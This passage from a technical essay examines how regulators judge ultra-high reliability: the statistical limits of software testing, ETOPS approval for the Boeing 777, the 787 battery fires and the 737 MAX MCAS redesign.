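In 1993 two papers examined whether other kinds of evidence could replace such long tests. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. The simplest way to shorten the test is to run many copies at once, but a thousand computers would still need 525 years to support the aviation figure. Another method is to plot how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli showed that this also takes far too long, because a very reliable program hardly ever fails and each point on the curve requires a failure.

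The most promising way around this problem was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and put their outputs to a vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version to one failure in 100,000 hours is at least conceivable. But the result depends entirely on independence, and to confirm independence by experiment, testers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which again means looking for an event that happens once in billions of hours. Butler and Finelli also found the arguments for assuming independence too weak, and experiments with multiple versions had already cast doubt on it.

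Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe after seeing a program run without failure. Suppose that the person starts with no particular opinion about its failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *T* hours is

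*t* / (*t* + *T*)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. A person can be reasonably confident about a million hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they were nearly that confident before it.

The dispute is then about what justifies the earlier confidence. Engineers might cite a disciplined development process, a mathematical proof, or the good record of similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence could justify a stronger claim than testing alone. But they argued that nobody could show that even all of it combined justified a claim close to one in a billion.

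Littlewood later chaired the British study group, which applied much the same reasoning to reactors. The group concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not depend on more. It thought separately written programs could help, but called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assumed complete independence between the programs. This is an argument against multiplying the two failure rates when one program backs up another. It does not apply to Sizewell B, where the system that backed up the computers contained no software.

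### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini themselves helped to develop the main reply to these limits, which is the argument, familiar from aircraft software, that a program may have no faults at all. Rushby distinguishes this "perfection" from correctness, because a perfect program also meets the requirements that its developers *should* have written. The difference matters in practice, since he reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from mistaken requirements and none from programming errors. The Darlington tables could establish correctness and improve the requirements, as when they exposed an ambiguity, but they could not reveal a hazard that none of the engineers had thought of.

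For a system that acts on demand, only an imperfect program can fail, so the probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is no more than

*P*(program is imperfect) × *P*(it fails on a demand, if it is imperfect)

Nuclear and aviation authorities can be seen as limiting different factors in this formula. Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and use random tests to limit the second. Aviation authorities rely on design assurance to make imperfection unlikely, and set the second factor to 1 by assuming that an imperfect program will fail.

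A regulator that gave credit for both could ask for less testing. If careful development and analysis justified 90% confidence that a shutdown program was perfect, the first factor would be 1 in 10. The tests would then need to support a second factor of only 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. That takes about 460 demands instead of 4,600.

The 90% is hard to justify because it is a judgement about one program, and nobody can measure it by running that program. A long record of similar programs, developed and checked in the same way, would help, but few industries have one. Rushby also warns that his version of the formula is simplified. A full treatment has to separate doubt about whether the program contains a fault from the randomness in which demands arise, and justify treating a person's beliefs about the two factors separately.

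He tries out the formula on aircraft and distrusts the flattering answer. No crash in passenger service had been blamed on software when he wrote, so one might conclude that the strictest level of design assurance leaves only about a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection. But software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, on aircraft types that had flown far less than a billion hours. Rushby thinks that the real failure rate of recent software may be around one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which plausibly limits the second factor to 1 in 1,000 even though they claim no credit for it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the chance of imperfection:

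10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures, design assurance leaves about 1 chance in 10,000 that a program is imperfect, which is 100,000 times higher than in the flattering answer. Both inputs are rough guesses, and Rushby offers the result only as a possibility. Still, it is a more believable achievement for human engineers, and it suggests that much of aircraft software's safety may come from testing that nobody takes formal credit for.

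The idea is most useful for a system with a simple monitor, which checks a complicated program and raises an alarm if it breaks a safety rule. An engineer can multiply the main program's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor works even when the main program fails. Simply multiplying the two programs' failure rates would be wrong, since a situation that makes one fail may also make the other fail. If the main program fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the engineer can claim that both fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. The monitor has to be simple enough that 99% confidence in its perfection is reasonable, and the engineer also has to account for false alarms.

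## The Boeing 777 and ocean flights on two engines

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine and loses all thrust only if both stop. Multiplying the engines' failure rates gives a tiny number, but, as with a program and its backup, that number is valid only if no single cause can stop both. For many years, American rules dealt with this risk by keeping twin-engine aircraft close to airports. Airlines needed special permission from the FAA to fly them on any route with a point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at one-engine cruising speed.

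This permission is called ETOPS, originally short for extended range operation with two-engine airplanes. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency first allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985 it offered 120 minutes to airlines that wanted to fly twins from the United States to Europe. In 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes, which opened most of the world to twins.

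Manufacturers had to justify these times with a record from airline service. Airlines flew a new type on ordinary routes until the fleet had run for about 250,000 engine hours (a twin adds two for each hour it flies). The FAA then looked at how often crews had lost or shut down an engine in flight. It accepted about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes, which usually also required a year of operation at 120. The manufacturer also had to trace the shutdowns to their causes and list the changes to parts, maintenance and procedures that would prevent more of them. Airlines had to make those changes before they could use the aircraft for ETOPS.

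### The odds of losing both engines

To see what the 0.02 limit achieves in a simplified case, suppose a flight lasts 7 hours, the nearest airport is always 3 hours away on one engine, and each engine stops 0.00002 times per hour.

1. The chance that one of the two engines stops during the flight is 2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600.
2. The chance that the other engine stops during the 3-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.
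3. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.00028 × 0.00006 = 1.68 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. Dividing by 7 gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.4 in a billion per flight hour.

This is slightly above the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, but within the factor of three that the FAA can accept. The length of the flight cancels out, so the risk depends only on the shutdown rate and the diversion time. Because the rate is squared, halving it to 0.01 would allow a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

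The estimate is pessimistic in some ways. Few flights stay three hours from an airport throughout, and engines fail mostly near the start of a flight. According to figures in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a later proposal about the 777, the shutdown rate during take-off is 6 to 16 times the average. But the remaining engine has to work harder during a diversion.

The assumption that the engines fail independently matters far more. One engine or the other stops 4 times in 100,000 flight hours. If 1 in 1,000 of those shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine before the aircraft could land, this shared cause alone would stop both engines 40 times in a billion hours.

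Maintenance mistakes can pose a greater risk. In an invented example, one mechanic services both engines before each flight. Once in 10,000 visits, the mechanic fits an oil seal wrongly, and half the time repeats the mistake on the other engine. If a badly fitted seal always stops the engine over the ocean, both engines stop once in 20,000 flights, or 140,000 flight hours. If the airline services the engines on separate visits, a new mistake affects only one engine, so both stop only if the other fails for an unrelated reason.

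| What stops both engines | Times per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated failures | 2.4 |
| A shared cause behind 1 shutdown in 1,000 | 40 |
| The same seal mistake on both engines | About 7,100 |
| A seal mistake on one engine, then an unrelated failure of the other | About 0.9 |

Shared causes would have to account for fewer than 1 in 17,000 shutdowns to add no more than the 2.4 from unrelated failures. At the permitted rate, a fleet would need more than 800 million engine hours to have 17,000 shutdowns, so nobody can establish by counting shutdowns that engines fail independently. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written programs.

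The FAA recorded ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors between 1982 and 2007. Contaminated fuel can also stop both engines, and so can running out of fuel, however reliable the engines are. In 1983 a twin-engine aircraft landed without power in North America because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost power in both engines and glided to the Azores after a fuel leak that its crew had not recognised.

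### Evidence in place of service

When Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 777 in June 1990, it also asked the FAA to approve 180-minute flights. The existing guidance allowed approval only on the basis of a service record, which the new aircraft would not have. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), an extra set of rules for the 777 alone, therefore required other evidence, and the agency considered no single part of it sufficient.

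The ordinary rules required an aircraft to remain safe after an engine stopped, so manufacturers had not treated preventing shutdowns as a major design objective. For the 777, Boeing first had to design the propulsion system to prevent failures that could shut down an engine.

To get approval, Boeing also had to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems of its earlier aircraft, including problems with suppliers' parts. For each relevant problem, it had to find the root cause and identify how to prevent the problem on the 777. Tests had to show that the remedies for past shutdowns and diversions worked. The FAA wanted to remove known causes of shutdowns to leave some margin for unknown ones.

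One commenter objected that old lessons lose their value when a design differs too much from its predecessors, and that new technology has no history to review. The FAA partly agreed, but replied that some lessons are general, such as designing connectors so that a mechanic cannot swap them by mistake. It also required separate tests of any technology new to the manufacturer.

The main tests were much longer than usual. One engine of each type, with its casing and accessories attached, had to complete 3,000 cycles on the ground, each equivalent to a flight. The FAA chose this number because 99% of the problems that had shut down engines on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within 3,000 cycles. The auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine, also had to complete 3,000 cycles if Boeing wanted to count it as a source of backup electricity.

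The FAA expected the tests to involve strong vibration, which had contributed to past failures, although the special conditions did not mention imbalance. Running an engine with an unbalanced rotor shakes the pipes and brackets around it, so weak ones fail sooner. Boeing did this in the ground test for a later version of the 737. The test also included three simulated 180-minute diversions. The FAA described that 737's design and testing as mirroring the 777's, except for one flight test.

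The exception was a programme of at least 1,000 flights for each engine type, simulating airline service with a complete aircraft. On at least 500 of those flights, the aircraft had to carry an engine that had already been through the 3,000-cycle test or a similar test. Mechanics had to follow the ordinary maintenance manuals, so that the programme would expose mistakes in them.

Boeing had to report every problem that could affect an ETOPS flight and prove that the fix worked. This tracking continued for the first 250,000 engine hours in service. One engine of each type also had to keep running in a test programme, with more use than any engine in the fleet, so that engineers could find new faults before they appeared in service. A board of FAA specialists reviewed the results and could recommend a delay or a shorter diversion time.

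### Could tests replace a fleet?

Seven commenters responded to the draft, and two opposed granting 180 minutes without any service experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and waiting for 20,000 engine hours if the engine was derived from an older one, or 50,000 if it used new technology. The FAA refused because it judged that the different kinds of evidence together made up for the missing service experience.

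A third commenter said that only close derivatives of earlier designs, never a completely new aircraft and engine, had been reliable enough for 180 minutes from the start. The FAA replied that the industry had never agreed on how to tell a new engine from a derivative, and gave the Airbus A320 as a counterexample. Four months after the A320 entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the limit, and it took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the fleet was small and had only two shutdowns in the first two years, so the FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable all along. Two shutdowns are weak evidence for that conclusion, though they also make the early rate nearly meaningless.

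The same commenter correctly argued that a test programme could not demonstrate such low failure rates statistically. Even if the 1,000 flights had averaged three hours, a generous assumption, the two engines would have run for a combined 6,000 hours. Engines with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would still have had a 30% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. To support the 0.02 limit with 99% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 230,000 engine hours without a shutdown, nearly as many as the service record it wanted to skip.

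The FAA conceded the point and did not include a numerical shutdown rate in the special conditions. It argued that new aircraft fall short of their predicted reliability mainly because of basic design and manufacturing defects, which thorough testing can find, and much less because of random failures. If that is right, a test can be valuable without measuring a rate, provided it exposes the defects and engineers recognise them.

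### Approval and refusal

The first 777 had Pratt & Whitney engines. Aviation Week's *FAA APPROVES 777 ETOPS TESTS* reported that the FAA let the 1,000 flights begin when the related ground tests were half complete. Norris reported that the programme included engine shutdowns in flight and 90 flights simulating airline service with United Airlines, the first customer. Boeing counted eight 180-minute diversions on one engine, according to a company press release copied into *How Boeing lost their way*, a discussion on a pilots' forum.

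The FAA approved 180 minutes on May 30, 1995, and United began service between London and Washington on June 7. FlightGlobal reported that the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which then coordinated European regulators, were set to grant only 120 minutes.

After a General Electric GE90 engine surged on a test aircraft, the FAA's board declined to approve the GE90's ETOPS plan. Norris reported that Boeing and General Electric then offered a new 3,000-cycle test and another review of the lessons learned. The 1,000 flights did not start until March 30, 1996, according to FlightGlobal, and the FAA approved the engine that October, about a year later than planned. It approved the Rolls-Royce version the same month.

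None of the three engine types had a major failure during its 1,000 flights, but other certification tests uncovered several design problems. The board made correcting them a condition of approval.

### What happened in service

Each engine type flew for at least a year without an in-flight shutdown. The FAA reports that the 12-month average shutdown rate then peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric. It describes all three as within the 0.02 limit, although General Electric's rate was just above it for a month.

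The start was rougher than the shutdown rates alone suggest. The FAA lists 24 early engine problems and labels eight of them in-flight shutdowns. The FAA was worried enough to ask whether the new process had failed, because several other problems could have shut down an engine in different circumstances. Boeing, the engine makers and the authorities kept the shutdown rate down by correcting faults quickly.

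At least four of the eight shutdowns came from mistakes in installation or maintenance. In one case, mechanics were installing new oil lines across the fleet to deal with an oil problem on the Pratt & Whitney engines, and somebody left a plastic shipping cap inside a line. The crew shut down the engine in August 1996 when its oil pressure fell. The same problem caused another shutdown six weeks later. No aircraft lost both engines, but during a fleet-wide upgrade a mechanic could make the same mistake on both of an aircraft's engines.

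The 3,000-cycle tests had already exposed signs of other faults, as the FAA had hoped. When engineers took the engines apart, they noted worn or damaged parts but classed them as minor deviations and did not investigate how the damage might progress. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failures.

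The later 737 showed more clearly that tests can miss faults. Boeing put it through much of the same process and asked for 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine hours in service. The fleet reached that figure in April 1998 without a shutdown. Between May and July, while the FAA was still considering the request, six engines shut down from three root causes. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, above the limit of 0.05. Boeing and the engine maker corrected the faults, and the FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had logged more than 300,000 engine hours. The FAA accepted that a clean test programme does not guarantee a reliable aircraft, and that it relies on problem tracking to catch what the tests miss.

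The FAA changed the 777's special conditions in October 2003, when Boeing was developing longer-range versions. According to the Federal Register (2003), engineers now had to take the ground-test engine apart completely and analyse whether any abnormality could cause a shutdown. In return, the FAA dropped the requirement for 1,000 flights, of which only 91 had lasted two hours or more. Short flights are good at revealing faults that appear at take-off, but trapped water may need hours at high altitude to freeze and cause a blockage. The new flight test therefore concentrated on long flights and diversions. *Boeing 777-300ER completes extended operations flight testing* (2004) reports that Boeing used two aircraft and made 38 flights totalling 267 hours, with eight tests on one engine.

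### The general rule of 2007

In 2007 the FAA made the approach available to every manufacturer. An applicant can still qualify a twin with 250,000 engine hours of service, or it can use the method developed for the 777. It can also combine the two, in which case 15,000 engine hours replace the demanding flight test. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the permitted shutdown rate is 0.01.

The JAA and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority thought the requirements too prescriptive. They also preferred a limit that tightened as diversions got longer, from 0.014 for 3 hours to 0.01 for 10 hours. The FAA kept a single figure because it considered independent engine failures unlikely enough at 0.01 that other risks should get more attention. The simplified calculation supports this. At that rate, even with a 10-hour diversion, the chance of both engines failing independently is only 2 in a billion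 per flight hour.

Pilots' unions asked the FAA for stricter requirements and got some of them. The American union ALPA objected that the draft required three independent electrical sources only for diversions beyond 180 minutes, although earlier guidance had required them on all ETOPS twins. The FAA restored the requirement. The British union BALPA argued that looking at some systems after the flight tests would not show whether they still worked, so the FAA added the option of testing them. The FAA rejected ALPA's request for a much more extensive inspection because a few hundred hours of flying would cause little visible wear.

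Several provisions address single causes that could stop both engines. Airlines must avoid scheduling the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot, they must have procedures to keep a mechanic from repeating a mistake on the second engine, and must verify the work. New two-pilot aircraft need an automatic warning when the remaining fuel falls below what the flight requires, early enough for the crew to divert safely.

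The FAA also extended parts of the rule to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. A cargo fire or a loss of cabin pressure can endanger an aircraft regardless of how many engines it has. Boeing found in a study that if a modern four-engine aircraft lost pressure in the middle of a 16-hour flight and had to descend to 10,000 feet, it might not have enough fuel to reach either end of the route.

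Manufacturers objected most directly to the draft's requirement that they correct every cause of a shutdown in service. Boeing and General Electric pointed out that investigators sometimes cannot find the cause, as later happened with the batteries of the Boeing 787. They proposed requiring only enough corrections to bring the shutdown rate within the limit. The FAA refused to let a manufacturer above the limit stop making corrections once it reached the limit, because new problems would probably appear later and use up the margin. But it agreed to excuse failures that nobody could explain or knew how to prevent. It also agreed to require no further corrections for fleets that already met the final rate, unless it judged a particular fault unsafe.

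## The Boeing 787 battery fires and a root cause that was never established

The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of identical design. The main battery supplies backup power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small extra turbine. Each battery has eight cells in an aluminium box. A lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, heating itself faster than it can shed the heat, and the liquid inside these cells is flammable.

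The ordinary rules dealt with older kinds of battery, so in September 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions for the 787's batteries. One required a design that prevented self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. Another required protection from the greatest heat that a short circuit in the battery or in a single cell could produce. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), the FAA had written the same conditions for the batteries in the Airbus A380's emergency lights, which had a different capacity. The FAA had noted that thermal runaway caused by overcharging gets worse as batteries get bigger.

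Only the pilots' union ALPA commented on the draft conditions. It wanted explosive and toxic gases kept out of the cabin and wanted the FAA to make clear that a battery fire was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that the conditions were already intended to prevent fires and hazardous accumulations of gas, and left them unchanged. The conditions did forbid what later happened, but Boeing's demonstration that the battery met them was weak.

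### One nail and 14,000 industrial cells

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to design and make the batteries. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs their safety analysis. Boeing classified smoke with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, and smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and designed protections against overcharging. It expected a short circuit inside a cell to do no more than make that cell vent smoke through a disc designed to burst.

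If one shorted cell could set the whole battery on fire, a single failure would lead to a condition Boeing had classified as catastrophic, which the single-failure rule forbids. Yet in its assessment, Boeing did not state the assumption that this could not happen or explain why it was sound.

The main evidence that a short circuit in one cell would not make others vent was a test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged preproduction battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The companies told the NTSB that they had done other nail tests but had no records of them. Boeing presented the 2006 result to the FAA at a briefing, and the certification tests did not include an internal short circuit.

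Boeing also needed to know how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. If cells fail at random at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours is

*e*^(−*rT*)

The Japan Transport Safety Board reports that the engineers used a 60% confidence level. They therefore chose *r* = 0.92/*T*, the rate at which a record with no failures would still have had a 40% chance of occurring. After adjusting for cell size, Boeing estimated that venting would occur about once in 10 million flight hours. At 99% confidence, the same record would have supported only *r* = 4.6/*T*, or about once in 2 million flight hours after the same adjustment.

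Two 787 batteries had already failed on the ground. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at the company designing the charger. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and another had then overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system, most likely because of another internal short circuit. The FAA knew about both failures, and the suppliers improved the battery's electrical protection after each. But the estimate included neither failure, since it drew only on the industrial cells.

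### Two failures in 52,000 hours

On January 7, 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 that had been delivered 18 days earlier was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. After the passengers had left, a cleaner noticed smoke in the cabin, and a mechanic found two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit (APU) battery. Firefighters needed about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one of them suffered a minor burn.

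Boeing had expected the ventilation system to remove smoke from a battery. But the valves that directed smoke overboard needed electricity, which came only from the APU when the engines were off. When the battery failed, the APU shut down and the valves lost power, so the system could not remove the battery's smoke.

Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when its main battery failed and the pilots noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu, where four of the 137 people on board were slightly injured on the evacuation slides. Both Japanese airlines with 787s stopped flying them that day. The FAA grounded the 787s flown by US airlines, and authorities elsewhere grounded theirs. The grounding lasted more than three months, according to AINonline's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

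By then the 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours. Suppose that Boeing's estimate was right and that the failures were independent:

1. The expected number of ventings in that time is 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00517.
2. For events this rare, the chance of two or more is about half the square of the expected number: 0.00517² ÷ 2 = 0.0000134, or about 1 in 75,000.

If the estimate applied to each battery separately, the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000. An airliner also has many systems with such estimates, and looking only at the one that failed makes a surprising result more likely. But even among a hundred such estimates, the chance that one would fail this badly is only about 1 in 750.

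The data also put a lower limit on the true rate. For two ventings in 51,662 hours to have at least a 1% chance, the rate must be one per 350,000 hours or higher, nearly 30 times the estimate. Two failures were enough to refute the estimate, although that many hours without a failure would have been too few to confirm it.

The low confidence level explains only a small part of the error. With the stricter figure of one in 2 million hours, the chance of two failures would still have been only 1 in 3,000. The bigger mistake was to assume that data from industrial cells applied to cells on an aircraft. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds were used or of the conditions they were exposed to, such as changes in altitude. Adding more industrial cells to the calculation would have made the answer look more precise without correcting that mistake.

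### Why one cell set off the others

The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit in cell 5 or cell 6 and spread from there. American and Japanese investigators then repeated the nail test under other conditions. Connecting the battery's metal case to the aircraft's electrical ground, as on a real 787, made a large difference:

| Test | Case grounded | Temperature | Cells that vented |
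|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the bay in flight, about 10–15°C | The pierced cell only |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | The pierced cell only |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | All eight |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Four before investigators ended the test |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | All eight |

In the grounded tests, the pierced cell swelled until it touched a metal bar that braced the battery. In one test, a current of up to 1,630 amperes ran through the case to ground. Electric arcs formed where the metal parts met and separated, and they heated the neighbouring cells. Without the ground wire, the current had no such path, but the fire could still spread through heat alone at 70°C, the battery's maximum approved temperature.

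The 2006 test result was therefore valid for a battery on a bench, but it gave little evidence about one installed in an aircraft, and a single trial could not show how much the outcome varied. Boeing said it had followed draft FAA guidance on safety analysis, which called for extra caution in either the analysis or the design wherever an applicant could not fully justify a critical assumption. Here, that would have meant either more tests or a battery installation that could survive the loss of all eight cells.

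Boeing's authorised engineers and the FAA's engineers both reviewed the assessment and missed the problem. The NTSB attributes this partly to poor traceability, as no document linked each special condition to the assumptions behind it, the requirements for the battery and the tests that would check them. Boeing had not specified how the battery should behave with one cell in runaway, so nothing in the paperwork prompted a reviewer to ask for a test of this. The available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA don't mention the assumption.

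Oversight of the factory was also limited. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice and reported 11 discrepancies, none of them about cell manufacturing. Neither Boeing nor the FAA audited GS Yuasa before the Boston fire. Boeing relied on Thales, and the FAA did not class the battery as critical because it considered it a redundant system.

### Four suspects

An internal short circuit explains why a cell overheated, but something must have caused the short circuit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, called the short circuit a "way point" in the chain of events and asked the NTSB to add a finding that nobody had determined the root cause. The NTSB acknowledged this in its analysis but left it out of its formal findings.

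The heat had destroyed most of the evidence inside the cells. Investigators were left with several suspects, and there were objections to each:

- **Manufacturing defects.** Workers at GS Yuasa flattened round windings by hand, which wrinkled the metal foil, and welding near open cells threw off metal particles. The factory's scans were too coarse to show individual layers of foil. The NTSB thought such defects could lead to short circuits, but the BEA objected that no one had found stray particles in the Boston battery.
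- **Hot rivets.** During simulated APU starts, a faulty joint in one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the film that separates its electrodes. The BEA replied that the tests had drawn more power than the specification allowed. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought this an unlikely explanation for Takamatsu, because the main battery's largest current is about a sixth of the APU battery's.
- **Cold.** Charging a cold battery can deposit metallic lithium, which may pierce the separator. Both failures happened in January. But GS Yuasa charged cells repeatedly at low temperatures without confirming any such deposits.
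- **Electrical disturbances.** The BEA and Thales suspected very brief surges, too fast for Boeing's flight-test equipment to record. Thales had supplied the battery system and was advising the BEA, so it had an interest in a cause elsewhere on the aircraft.

The two failures may not even have had the same cause.

### A fix for a fire of unknown origin

Before the 777 entered service, Boeing had to trace past problems to their root causes and show that it had dealt with them. That was impossible here. Instead, Boeing listed about 80 possible causes, sorted them into groups and changed the design to address each group. It also assumed that the changes might fail. The FAA made the new design mandatory in April 2013, and the NTSB sets out its three layers:

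1. To make a cell less likely to fail, Boeing insulated each one electrically, secured its terminals with locking nuts and improved the drainage of moisture. It also narrowed the voltage range in which the battery operated, and tightened manufacturing and acceptance tests.
2. To keep a failure from spreading, it added insulation between the cells and between each cell and the case. Vents in the case let hot gas escape.
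3. To protect the aircraft if the whole battery burned, it put the case inside a sealed stainless steel enclosure. When pressure builds up, a metal disc bursts and the gas leaves the aircraft through a titanium duct.

The first layer depends on having guessed the right causes. The second doesn't depend on what started the short circuit, and the third works even if the second fails. An industry guideline on aircraft development had already suggested this approach for doubtful assumptions: show that the design limits the harm if the assumption turns out to be wrong. (Engineers would later put run-time limits around a neural network for similar reasons.)

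An applicant who relies on containment has to prove that the enclosure will hold, which is still difficult. By January 2014, battery cells had vented on three occasions in 250,000 flight hours. Suppose that rate continued and every venting would destroy the aircraft if the enclosure failed. To bring the risk down to one in a billion per hour, the enclosure could fail in no more than about 1 in 12,000 ventings. Engineers cannot burn 12,000 batteries to check this, so the applicant has to argue from physics. Eight cells can release only so much heat and gas, and engineers can test an enclosure against the worst case. In two tests, Boeing heated a cell of the original battery until it vented inside the enclosure.

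### Whether to fly without knowing the cause

The case for returning the 787 to service was that the hazard was fire, and the enclosure would contain a fire whatever the cause. Waiting for an explanation might have kept the aircraft on the ground indefinitely, because the evidence had burned. Investigators still had not found the root cause when they published their reports in late 2014. The FAA took a similar view of engines in 2007, when it excused manufacturers from correcting shutdowns that nobody could explain.

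Critics could answer that engineers who do not know what caused a failure cannot say how often it will recur or what else the cause might damage. If surges in the electrical system caused the fires, for instance, a steel box around the battery would not stop the surges. The journalist Christine Negroni objected in 2014 that 787s were flying hours from the nearest airport with a battery that still baffled its designers. She was responding to the Japanese finding that parts of the battery system had operated outside their design limits.

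The most important example was the contactor, a switch that disconnects the battery if it overcharges. In tests by Boeing and the Japan Transport Safety Board, it also disconnected the battery when a cell vented, although nothing had been overcharged. This matters because the main battery is there for the unlikely case in which several other power sources fail. The enclosure protects the aircraft from a burning battery, but it cannot replace the lost power. The Japanese board asked the FAA to reassess this risk, along with the estimated failure rate.

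The decision to let the 787 fly again looks sound with respect to fire risk, provided the enclosure works as designed. It is harder to defend as a judgement that the battery itself had become reliable. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing found that the 787 was "soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. Eight months later the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to notice the design flaw as part of the probable cause of the Boston fire. By then the FAA was helping to revise the industry standard for such batteries, partly to add a test in which engineers force one cell into thermal runaway. The 787's original battery had never had to pass that test.

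The first battery failure in service under the new design occurred on January 14, 2014. A technician preparing a Japan Airlines 787 for departure from Narita, near Tokyo, saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014). One cell of the main battery had vented. The other seven still held their normal voltage, and the enclosure sent the escaping electrolyte overboard.

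The first layer had failed but the second had worked, so the enclosure had to deal with only one failed cell. The Narita incident was good evidence that the new design could handle a small failure, but it did not test the enclosure against a full battery fire.

It is also unclear whether the redesign had made ventings rarer. There had been two in the first 52,000 hours and one in the next 200,000 or so. If the redesign had made no difference and the three had occurred at random across all 250,000 hours, the chance of at least two occurring in the first 52,000 would have been about one in nine. All three happened in January, and Boeing's diagram of possible causes, drawn up after the first two, left out the effects of cold.

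## The 737 MAX's return to service

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes in less than five months, one off Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killed 346 people. It let the aircraft return to service on November 18, 2020. In both accidents, a single faulty sensor led a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

Before the aircraft could return, Boeing had to redesign MCAS. The FAA made every compliance finding on the new version itself, delegating none to Boeing's engineers. The FAA (2020) reported that its staff worked more than 60,000 hours and spent only about 50 of them on the agency's own flight and simulator tests. Boeing spent more than 4,000 hours on tests, so it still produced most of the evidence.

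### Two sensors instead of one

Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, because the MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward. When a pilot raises the nose very steeply, the engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensates by swivelling the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It responds to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures this angle.

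Boeing began to redesign MCAS within weeks of the first crash. The new version differed in three main ways:

1. The software compares the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
2. MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises past its threshold.
3. It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

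Boeing could not set the limit much lower, because readings from healthy vanes also differ slightly. To handle some smaller errors, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its previous result. Suppose the true angle is a steady 4 degrees and a damaged vane's reading swings between 2 and 6. Once the result has settled at 4, it stays there, because the median of 4, 4 and either 2 or 6 is 4.

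MCAS normally uses two sensor vanes, but if the aircraft detects a failure in one vane's electrical circuit, MCAS continues with the other alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could still act only once and move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.

In May 2019 a Technical Advisory Board examined the software. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a government transport research centre, and none had worked on the original certification. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the Board reported no problems with the software process and was highly confident that the software met its requirements.

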